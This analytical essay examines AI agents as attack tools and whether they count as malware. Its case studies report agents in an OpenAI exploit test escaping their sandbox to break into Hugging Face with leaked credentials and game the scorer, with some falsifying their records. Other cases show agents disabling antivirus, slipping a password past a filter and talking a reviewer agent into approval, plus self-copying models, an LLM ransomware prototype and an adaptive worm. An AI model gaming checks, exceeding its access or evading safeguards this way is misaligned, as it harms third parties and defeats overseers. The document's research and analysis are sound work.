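Three security companies agree that attackers are turning to agents. In August, Unit 42 said the first waves of attacks with agents had arrived (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly moving from simple prompting to autonomous frameworks with several agents. Trend Micro found two separate groups with strikingly similar methods using agents against governments and financial organizations in Latin America.

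These companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and several of their reports end by recommending their own products. But their specialists can be more restrained than their headlines. One told Unit 42 that fully autonomous attacks were still an emerging capability, and expected attackers to use AI mainly to improve the existing stages of an attack.

Together, the reports from Anthropic, Sysdig, Hunt.io, Unit 42 and Trend Micro describe roughly twenty campaigns, though some of Unit 42's may overlap. That is far more than anyone had documented by early 2025, so the increase is probably real. The total is still tiny compared with the millions of attempts a single honeypot can record, most of which come from simple automated scans.

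The true number of campaigns is certainly higher, but how much higher is hard to say. Investigators learned of the attack on the Thai ministry and the campaign against 460 targets because the attackers left their files open to the internet. In other cases, investigators recognized agents by the notes that models leave in the code they write. An attacker who avoided these mistakes might look like an ordinary intruder or go unnoticed.

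## Agents that broke in without an attacker

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. The intruder turned out to be a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not find out about the attack until July 20.

This intrusion left a much fuller record than most attackers' campaigns do. OpenAI had the agents' messages and much of the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, and it let outside researchers examine both.

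### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well models can exploit flaws in software. In each task, an agent must break into a practice program and retrieve secret text called a flag. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another such organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the instructions allowed agents to exploit only one specified flaw per task and warned that any other approach would fail.

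The agents had permission to attack, but only inside a sandbox. They had no direct internet connection, and each was supposed to work alone. But they could all download software from the same internal package store, which could reach the internet.

OpenAI ran the models without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests so that it could measure their full abilities. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the reviewing model that OpenAI uses in its public products. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

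### Warning signs from May to July

Agents had begun leaving each other notes two months earlier, during training. On May 12, an agent couldn't get a file its task required, so it left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. By May 26, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information in the notes.

People at OpenAI saw several parts of this without recognizing how serious it was:

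| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet | A team observed both |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the package store | Responders traced an alert to the test and advised that it could continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the store until it failed | Rebuilt the store, which erased the notes, and resumed testing |
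| July 8–9 | Started a new message board and reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| July 10–13 | Found credentials and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 17 | Continued to target OpenAI's own network | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research servers | Investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
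| July 20–21 | Had lost access to Hugging Face a week earlier | Made the connection, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the notes were, although another team had seen an agent using them in May.

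Rebuilding the store closed one route and erased the notes, but it didn't change the models or their tasks. About a day after testing resumed, agents had a new message board.

### How the agents shared the work

The first post on the new board was a request for help from an agent that had judged its task impossible. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the board and posted over a thousand messages. By July 13, according to METR, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

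The attack depended on chaining, as agents used one another's discoveries at almost every step:

1. An agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might help with the test, and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials for the site.
2. On July 10, another agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that someone had left exposed in a public dataset. It posted them on the board.
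3. Early on July 11, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal files. Other agents repeated this and shared the company credentials that they obtained.
4. That afternoon, a different agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server and began coordinating others.

The figure of 14 comes from OpenAI. METR's separate account mentions two working credentials, and neither report explains the difference. Sharing even one working credential is dangerous. An agent running on GPT-5.6 later used a company credential from the board to read protected data.

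The agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's workers, which are servers that process datasets. They gained full control of at least one server and downloaded four private collections of the company's code. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

Agents specialized as the work grew. Some searched for credentials, some looked for ways into more systems, and others assigned jobs. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10% of the assignments on the board during its active periods. Agents also adopted rules for shared equipment, such as asking others to hold off or giving them a chance to veto a plan.

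The agents often coordinated poorly. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. The group could still try many approaches at once, and agents whose runs were ending passed their notes to others.

Some agents gave up their own chances of passing the test to help the group. Coordinators found agents that were nearly out of time and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, and some agreed. This makes it hard to explain the incident as a thousand agents each trying to raise its own score.

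Some agents also dropped their objections when other agents asked them to proceed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization, although the other agent had no right to approve an attack either. Lupinacci and colleagues had found the same weakness in much simpler tests.

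The attack slowed early on July 12, when many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so the stoppage was probably not a deliberate attempt to end it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### What the agents were looking for

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts said they were trying to steal the answers, but METR found that agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task within hours of starting the message board. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag.

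The scorer OpenAI used did not make that check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

METR used a model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes the search for solutions more. The two accounts are compatible, because an earlier attempt might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it.

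### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the behavior to several habits that its training encouraged. It trains models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. That includes cheating that earns a reward, which researchers call reward hacking.

In one training task, an agent had to create a social media post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent explored the computer, discovered that it had administrator rights and used them to change the time. Another agent had to recreate a piece of software, but instead gained access to the original and copied it. Both agents received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

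Persistence made the problem worse, because the longer an agent worked on an impossible task, the more opportunities it had to try something outside the rules. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that did more reasoning on a task were also more likely to join the board.

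The agents also adopted goals from their peers. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among themselves with an official tool, and it thinks this habit persisted when the tool was absent. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

This explanation fits the evidence well, especially the concentration on unsolved tasks. But OpenAI reached it by searching old training records for behavior like that in the incident, which can show that the behavior became more common but not how much each cause contributed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* emphasizes the less flattering part of the explanation, that OpenAI's own training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

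The missing safeguards probably mattered a lot. In OpenAI's later tests, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when they ran with the framework and standing instructions of its public products. OpenAI also found that its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it checked. These are preliminary results from the company responsible for the incident, but they suggest the incident is a poor guide to how often Codex would behave this way on a customer's computer.

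These results are less reassuring about agents in general, because much of the protection came from the framework around the model, and anyone who builds their own framework can leave that protection out.

### Limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behavior and gave them unusually good access, including about 1,300 unredacted records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

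The researchers could examine only part of the incident. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records began on July 7. These limits excluded the training in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own servers. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, apart from the removals the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

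METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from inviting investigators. It says this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stands by its findings.

The biggest weakness was the analysis. The records were too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. METR could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis had lied. Some of the attacking agents had also falsified records of their own actions.

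The figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages are fairly reliable because the researchers could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. The findings about motives are less certain because they rely on a model's interpretation of other models' reasoning, and that reasoning may not fully explain what the agents did.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR summarizes the prompt's main restriction, but outsiders can't check whether other wording encouraged the agents to keep going regardless of the consequences.

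### The objection that the agents had not gone rogue

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed with the many headlines that said the agents had gone "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. In his view, the system simply cheated on a test, and OpenAI had been "probably slightly reckless" to let it get so far.

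Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, replied that "rogue" is a fair word for behavior that goes far beyond what a developer intended, even if the model has no malicious goals. He also thought hacking another company was clearly an unacceptable way to complete the task.

Woodward and Hobbhahn spoke in July, before the detailed reports came out. The reports support Woodward on one point, because the agents' reasoning was mostly about passing the test and helping one another. METR found only rare, weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people. Nothing suggests that they set out to harm Hugging Face.

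OpenAI's instructions restricted the agents to one flaw in one practice program, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that they were going further. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

A few agents refused to join after seeing what was on the board, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, although the group was already using stolen credentials. These objections rarely changed what the group did. Over 90% of the agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it.

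None of the agents in METR's records tried to alert a person, and METR found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A company that expects its agents to report one another would need to give them a way to do so and train them to use it.

Whether or not software needs a harmful intention to count as malware, the immediate effects on Hugging Face were much the same as those of an ordinary attack. The company had to find the agents, shut them out and replace credentials. It disclosed limited damage and found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models.

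### Experiments with ordinary office work

The agents in OpenAI's test had at least received a hacking task. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes experiments in which agents broke security rules while doing office work. Irregular, an AI security company, built a simulated network for a fictional company called MegaCorp and gave agents three routine jobs. Each job ran into a security control:

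| Job | Obstacle | What the agents did | What in the setup encouraged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a document on an internal website | The site denied access | Gained administrator access and retrieved it | A lead agent would not accept denied access as a reason to stop |
| Download a file to a backup server | Antivirus software blocked the file, which was malware | Found an administrator's password, disabled the antivirus software and downloaded the file | The agent could run commands, and the password was in a local file |
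| Write a social media post from a technical document | A filter blocked a password in the draft | Disguised the password so that the filter missed it | A malicious user had asked for a post containing the password |

The backup agent did roughly what the bookkeeper's agent might do after failing to open the fourth invoice.

In the social media case, the reviewing agent initially refused to approve the post because it exposed a password. The other agent argued that management had already approved the post and that failing to finish would cost the company money, and the reviewing agent gave in. A second agent is therefore a weak safeguard if the agent it is checking can talk it out of its objections.

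Irregular says that these behaviors occurred in "a meaningful fraction of runs" and did not result from adversarial prompting or deliberately unsafe design. The second claim understates the role of the setup. A malicious user requested the password in the social media case, and the backup agent received a request for a file that was actually malware. Irregular also mentions instructions that told agents to find a way past errors or that a task was "urgent and must be completed", so an agent that followed them was partly doing what its developer asked.

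Irregular replies that developers commonly write instructions like these because they help agents finish their work. Many real companies may therefore have created similar conditions by accident, which is a good reason to take the results seriously. But the experiments are better evidence that such conditions can lead to break-ins than that agents "are autonomously hacking" companies today, as Irregular writes in its summary. Researchers could test how much the urging matters by giving the same agents the same jobs with instructions to stop and report whenever a security control blocks them.

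A few real cases also exist. Irregular cites a programming agent that ran into a login barrier in February 2026 while trying to stop a web server. The agent found another route to administrator rights and used it without asking.

### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar behavior. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents. In each, Claude gained unauthorized access to the working systems of a different organization.

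Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. The environment belonged to Irregular, one of Anthropic's testing partners. Claude had been trying to find a flag on another machine in a fictional scenario, and the task did not prescribe a method. The models involved in the incidents included Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful, and an internal research model.

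The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, is somewhat misleading, because Claude's environment already had a connection that it should not have had. OpenAI's agents had to defeat the isolation around them. Anthropic's incidents are therefore weaker evidence of what agents can overcome, but they show how an ordinary configuration mistake can expose outsiders to a capable agent.

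Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a low rate, about one in 47,000. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments alone, so companies that test on this scale can expect rare failures. The rate comes from Anthropic's own review and covers only tests, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude might cause such incidents when working for customers.

According to Chan's report, two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusions. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but it is a technology company with its own security staff. Other victims may learn about such a break-in only if the company that ran the agent finds it and tells them.

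### The European Commission's response

The incidents may become the first major test of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. In October 2026, the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that the European Commission could open formal investigations as early as December, although the decision could slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It wants to know more about the break-ins and whether they affected any organizations in the EU. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2 and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

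The Commission may have trouble applying the Act, because the Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during internal testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. The Next Web adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, a model OpenAI never intended to release.

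## Whether such agents are malware

Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, so whether they acted as malware depends partly on whether malware needs a harmful purpose. Official definitions differ on this. The difference matters in practice because a company that thinks of malware as hostile software may overlook the threat from a useful program that its own staff installed.

### Definitions by intent and by effect

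NIST lists more than a dozen definitions of malware, many of them nearly identical. The most common covers any program "intended to perform an unauthorized process" that harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability by leaking secrets, making data unreliable or stopping people from using the system.

Some entries on the list are narrower. One covers only software "designed and operated by an adversary". Several require that someone insert the program into the victim's system, usually covertly, and another requires that it infect a host.

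Nearly all of these definitions are based on intent. A definition can instead be based on effect, meaning only what the software does. IADC Lexicon's *Malware*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, includes one of each. The one from an international standard defines malware as software "designed with malicious intent". The other, from a US government portal for cybersecurity careers, defines it as software that compromises a system's operation by performing an unauthorized function, and doesn't mention intent.

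Zeltser's *What is Malware?* gives a shorter definition, based on experience of fighting malware: "code that is used to perform malicious actions". This definition depends on how someone uses the code rather than why someone wrote it, which suits agents better because the same agent can do very different things for different people.

Defining malware by its effect would exclude ransomware that crashes before it encrypts anything, despite its harmful intent. It would also include a faulty update that locks thousands of people out of their computers, which hardly anyone would call malware. Defining malware by intent requires investigators to work out what somebody wanted, often without knowing who that person is.

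### Cohen's harmless virus

The earliest formal definition of a computer virus did not mention harm. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) dates the idea of a virus to November 3, 1983, when it began as an experiment for a weekly seminar on computer security. The computers' administrators agreed to the experiments.

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself. The copying makes it a virus, and Cohen points out that a virus "need not be used for evil purposes". A virus could, for example, ask the user's permission, compress a program, and attach itself to decompress the program when someone runs it. Cohen thought this could save more than half the disk space programs used.

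Most malware does not infect other programs. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)* says that people still incorrectly use "virus" for every kind of malicious code.

Two of Cohen's other observations apply well to agents. Cohen treats every program as a surrogate for the user who runs it, so a virus spreads with the rights of each person who runs an infected program and doesn't have to defeat any permission check. Cohen also argues that data and programs are not fundamentally different, because information becomes a program when something interprets it as one. An invoice with a hidden instruction is only data to a printer, but it can work like a program when an agent reads it.

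*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) also proves that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. If such a procedure existed, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and infects other programs only if the answer is "not a virus". Either answer would then be wrong.

Although the proof rules out a perfect test for all programs, it allows a useful test for most of them, and antivirus products recognize a great deal of malware. But inspecting an agent's code reveals less than inspecting an ordinary program's, because the agent's behavior also depends on its model and on the text it will read later.

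### Ransomware 3.0

Researchers have built at least two systems that, judging by their design, would almost certainly be malware in an attacker's hands. *Ransomware 3.0*, by Raz, Udeshi and colleagues at New York University (2025), describes ransomware that contains plain-language instructions instead of ready-made attack code. A language model turns the instructions into code during the attack. It searches the user's files for valuable ones, decides whether to copy, encrypt or destroy them, and then writes a ransom note addressed to the victim.

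Although "the adversary initiates" the attack, no person takes part after the launch. The prototype covers only part of a real attack. It was assumed to be on the victim's computer already, and it was not allowed to gain further rights or spread to other machines.

They tested it with two of OpenAI's open-weight models on a personal computer, a company server and a small computer that stood in for an industrial controller. For each machine, they prepared ten collections of 200 to 500 files and planted ten sensitive files in each collection, such as tax returns, password lists or equipment settings. The models found this share of the planted files:

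| Machine | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 78% | 83% |
| Company server | 72% | 78% |
| Industrial controller | 38% | 48% |
| Average | 63% | 69% |

Raz and colleagues suggest that the models did worse on the controller because its important files are less obviously private. A tax return is easy to recognize, but a model may need to read a settings file to see that a machine depends on it.

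Washington Square News (2025), the university's student newspaper, reported that the models found 63–96% of sensitive content, but the 96% is the share of the larger model's chosen files on which its attack worked. If the attack worked equally well on all the files the model chose, it would have hit about two-thirds of the valuable ones (69% × 96%).

Finding ten files among a few hundred is also a fairly easy test. A real personal computer may hold hundreds of thousands of files, including many that look important but aren't.

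Both models were unreliable. The larger one often refused to write code that would reveal what was in the sensitive files, and that step succeeded in only 10–40% of runs, depending on the machine. When it failed, the ransom note lacked personal details, but the attack still went ahead with the files the model had already picked. The smaller model refused less often but made more mistakes. It implemented the specified encryption correctly in only one of the eight cases in which its code ran.

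Raz and colleagues found that the models never wrote exactly the same code twice. This is a problem for antivirus products that recognize malware by comparing it with known samples. But unlike ordinary ransomware, the prototype has to contact a model repeatedly, and defenders may be able to notice or block those contacts.

### How the prototype became PromptLock

In August 2025, the security company ESET found the prototype on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus products to check. The company did not know who had made it. ESET (2025) named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware.

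The mistake was smaller than some retellings suggest. ESET had not seen PromptLock in any attack, and its original announcement described the program as a proof of concept or unfinished work. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that NYU researchers had uploaded the file themselves during final testing. Raz told CyberScoop that the story spread so widely because people presented the program as "in the wild", meaning criminals were already using it.

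ESET updated its report on September 3, after the researchers contacted it, but still calls the samples "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware". NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* describes the same program as "not actual malware but a research prototype". *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, also from NYU Tandon, adds that the program doesn't work outside a laboratory.

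The university and ESET agree about what happened but not about what to call the program. The university bases its description on why its researchers wrote the program, while ESET goes by what the program was built to do to a computer, since it had no victims. ESET's approach makes sense for a company that has to decide whether to block a file before it learns who wrote it.

### The adaptive worm

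*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm from Toronto that breaks into other computers and copies itself to them, which the New York prototype could not do. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, relied on a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. The Toronto worm uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine, so fixing one flaw doesn't stop it.

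The worm's model is open-weight and can run on computers the worm has taken over, so the attacker pays nothing extra for each new infection, and no AI company can cut off the worm's access to the model. Unlike the worms that spread through agents' messages, this one can infect computers that aren't running an agent.

The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days each time. On average, it got this far:

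| Stage | Average per run | Share of the 33 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified a vulnerability | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator rights | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities found gives 73.8%, so that figure is the share of found vulnerabilities that the worm successfully exploited. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeated the 73.8%. The error makes little difference to the conclusion, and the paper's figure for infected hosts, 61.8%, is correct.

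Persistence explains much of the worm's success. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, and the rest usually failed because the model made mistakes in the code it wrote, but new copies kept trying the machines that earlier ones had failed to enter. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82% of the time (1 − 0.56³). Real attempts were not independent, since some machines were much harder to exploit than others, but the calculation shows how an unreliable model can still be dangerous if nobody stops it from trying again.

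The worm could also use information newer than its model. The researchers set up three more machines with flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training. The worm could read public descriptions of these flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It did not discover any previously unknown flaws.

### How far the worm's results go

The researchers planted at least one exploitable flaw on every machine and installed no antivirus software or active firewall. Every machine could also reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. The 70% success rate therefore applies to vulnerable, undefended machines. If only a fifth of the machines on a real network had such flaws, the worm would compromise 14% of the network at the same rate, and it might spend much of its time trying machines it couldn't enter.

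The worm is also slow. It took about five days to reach half the network because the model has to reason at length about each target. A real worm might take longer, since the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of processors instead of limiting the worm to those it captured. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers therefore demonstrated spreading and self-sufficiency mostly in different experiments.

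They also chose not to make the worm hide, and it left consistent traces that network monitoring could detect. They withheld the model's name, much of the design and the code, and plan to give access only to vetted researchers. This precaution is sensible, but for now it means most outsiders can't check how much the worm's success depended on particular choices.

Some security specialists were unimpressed. Trevor Horwitz, security chief at TrustNet, told TechTarget that AI worms are an evolution of familiar problems rather than a new category of risk. "Real enterprise networks are messy," he said, and their old systems and security tools would make it harder for a worm to spread than in a laboratory. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) quotes another skeptic, Michael Agee, who considers the worm at best a laboratory demonstration in an environment full of easy targets.

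Mike Wilkes, security chief at Aikido Security, pointed out that large companies tend to have forgotten devices, exceptions to their own rules and outdated systems, the weaknesses the AI worm looks for. He assumed attackers were already working on something similar but didn't think anyone needed to panic. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the work, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* and noted that defenders can use the same technology to find and fix weaknesses.

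As skeptics say, the experiment can't show how the worm would do against a well-defended company. But the model dates from 2025, and coding errors caused most of the failed attempts. Newer models make such errors less often, so I would be surprised if the worm's current error rate protected anyone for long.

Guan and colleagues also address whether they created malware, without answering yes or no. They say they created a "proof-of-concept prototype in a controlled environment" and left out standard features that make malware hard to detect or remove. But their paper defines a worm as malware and describes the aim as showing that AI makes "standalone, self-replicating malware" possible.

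### The argument for calling agents malware

The New York and Toronto prototypes settle whether someone can build malware around a language model. Whether an ordinary agent, such as Claude Code or OpenClaw, can also operate as malware is a harder question. The argument that it can goes roughly like this:

1. Agents perform the same operations as malware, such as searching files, collecting credentials and running commands.
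2. They choose these operations without a person approving each step.
3. They may serve someone other than the host's owner.
4. They can therefore operate as autonomous malware.

One objection to the claim about operations is that plenty of legitimate software performs them. A backup program reads all of a user's files and sends copies to another company's servers. Antivirus software runs with administrator rights, examines everything on a computer, and deletes what it classifies as dangerous. If these operations were enough to make a program malware, software that most offices use would count as malware.

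A defender of the argument can reply that a backup program's developers decided what it copies and where the copies go. A sentence in a supplier's invoice can't make it send the payroll to the supplier. An agent might back up the files one day and give them to a stranger the next, with no change to its code. Raz and colleagues expect it to become increasingly difficult to distinguish legitimate AI tools from packages with hidden malicious instructions.

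This reply explains why an agent is riskier than a backup program, but it doesn't justify calling the agent malware on the basis of its operations. An agent's ability to search for passwords is a reason to be careful about what it can access, but it isn't evidence that the agent is stealing them.

Critics can also object that people still set the goals. In most of the known attacks that used agents, a person chose the target or the strategy, and even the New York prototype needs someone to launch it. On this view, the agent is a tool, and calling it autonomous attributes a person's decision to the software.

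An agent can be malware even if a person sets its goals, because people set the goals of ordinary malware too. WannaCry's developers decided what it would do, released it, and approved none of the individual infections. "Autonomous" describes an agent better than a traditional worm, however, because the worm acts unattended but follows choices its developers made beforehand, while the agent makes new choices after it inspects the machine.

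The claim about approval is false for some agents. Claude Code's manual mode requires approval for most commands, while OpenClaw's default settings don't. So this part of the argument depends on an agent's settings, which its owner can quickly change.

The most serious objection to calling such an agent malware is that its owner consented to it. The bookkeeper installed the agent deliberately, gave it access to the files and wants it to use them. Cohen makes a similar distinction with the compression virus, which is still a virus but isn't a Trojan horse, because it always asks permission before acting.

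However, consenting to an agent's presence does not mean consenting to everything it does. People also install Trojan horses willingly, because they look like useful programs, but don't agree to the harmful functions hidden inside. Similarly, the bookkeeper agreed to have an assistant that handles invoices, but not to let a supplier direct it.

Consent is much harder to judge when the instructions are broad. A bookkeeper who asks an agent to summarize last month's invoices hasn't said whether it may look for another way to open a file after an error. Even if asked, the bookkeeper would have no right to let the agent use a colleague's password. Similarly, OpenAI had agreed to run its agents on its own servers, but only Hugging Face could give them permission to run commands on Hugging Face's.

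The third step of the argument therefore needs a small correction. Whether an agent is acting as malware depends less on whether it serves the owner of the computer it runs on than on whether someone entitled to authorize its actions did so. With that change, the argument supports its cautious conclusion that agents can operate as autonomous malware, but not the stronger claim that they are malware, because the same program may act with full authorization for years and then briefly exceed it.

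Security teams already deal with something similar. Intruders often use a company's own remote-administration software to move around its network. Investigators treat this as an attack, but they don't usually conclude that the software was malware.

### How agents differ from classic malware

An agent that operates as malware still behaves differently from most malware of the past. The Toronto worm combines features of both:

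| | Classic malware | Ordinary agent | Toronto worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Mostly fixed before release | Model generates commands as it works | Model generates attacks for each target |
| Persistence | Often installs itself so that it survives a restart | Owner may want it running all the time, and hostile text can stay in its memory | Other copies continue if one stops |
| Copying | Worms and viruses copy themselves, many other kinds don't | Not part of its normal work | Copies itself to each machine it can |
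| Concealment | Often hides from the owner and security software | Owner knows it is there, but its actions can look like the owner's | None, by the researchers' choice |
| Dependence on a model | None | Complete, often on a company's servers | Complete, but can use captured machines |

Persistence and concealment are less useful warning signs for agents than for classic malware. An unfamiliar program that starts whenever the computer does is suspicious, but a personal assistant is supposed to do that. It also doesn't need to hide, because its owner expects it to open files and send messages.

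Self-copying remains a clearer difference between agents and malware, though some models will do it with little encouragement. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes tests by Xudong Pan, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, and colleagues. Of 32 models, 11 copied themselves when given prompts such as an instruction to avoid being killed. Because the prompts gave the models a reason to make copies, the result shows that some models can and will copy themselves when prompted this way. It doesn't suggest that a bookkeeper's agent will do so during routine work.

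Agents' main weakness compared with classic malware is that they depend on a model. The company that supplies the model can refuse requests or close an attacker's account, unless the attacker runs an open-weight model. A capable model still needs a powerful processor, which many devices don't have, but this may not limit attackers for much longer. *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Arntz, 2026) reports a warning that small models could spread across vulnerable smart devices within months.

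None of these differences determines whether a program is malware. One that steals passwords once and then deletes itself is malware, even though it neither persists nor copies itself. The table is more useful for deciding what to look for after an incident. Removing a malicious file may be enough to clean up some classic malware, but reinstalling a hijacked agent will not help much if the hostile text is still in a folder the agent reads.

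### Four cases

The two kinds of definition give different answers for some agents and the same answer for others:

| Case | Malware by intent? | Malware by effect? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier hijacks the bookkeeper's assistant | The supplier's text is, the assistant isn't | Yes, while the assistant follows the text |
| An attacker runs an agent | Yes, if the user's purpose counts | Yes, if the attack succeeds |
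| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes |
| An administrator runs a maintenance script | No | No, if it works as planned |

In the case of the hijacked assistant, it seems best to call the supplier's text the malware. The supplier wrote it to make a computer do something unauthorized, whereas the developers didn't build the assistant for that purpose. On Cohen's account of data and programs, a sentence in an invoice acts as a program for anything that interprets it as one, which answers fairly well the objection that such a sentence isn't software. Brodt and colleagues make much the same choice when they call such prompts "promptware". The assistant is then the confused deputy that carries out the text's instructions, and the bookkeeper can safely use it again after removing the text and repairing any damage.

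An attacker's agent can be hard to classify because many attackers use general-purpose software. Hermes, the agent that the attacker used in the Thai finance ministry, has many legitimate users. It would not be malware under a definition that considers only the original developers' intentions, but under Zeltser's definition it would be malware in that attacker's hands. Counting it as malware is more sensible, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the label by downloading a popular program instead of writing one.

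An attacker's agent can also run on the attacker's own computer and send commands to the victim's over the network. Several of NIST's definitions require malware to be inserted into the victim's system, and an agent used this way is not. It resembles a human intruder more than malware, and the victim may never find a copy to analyze.

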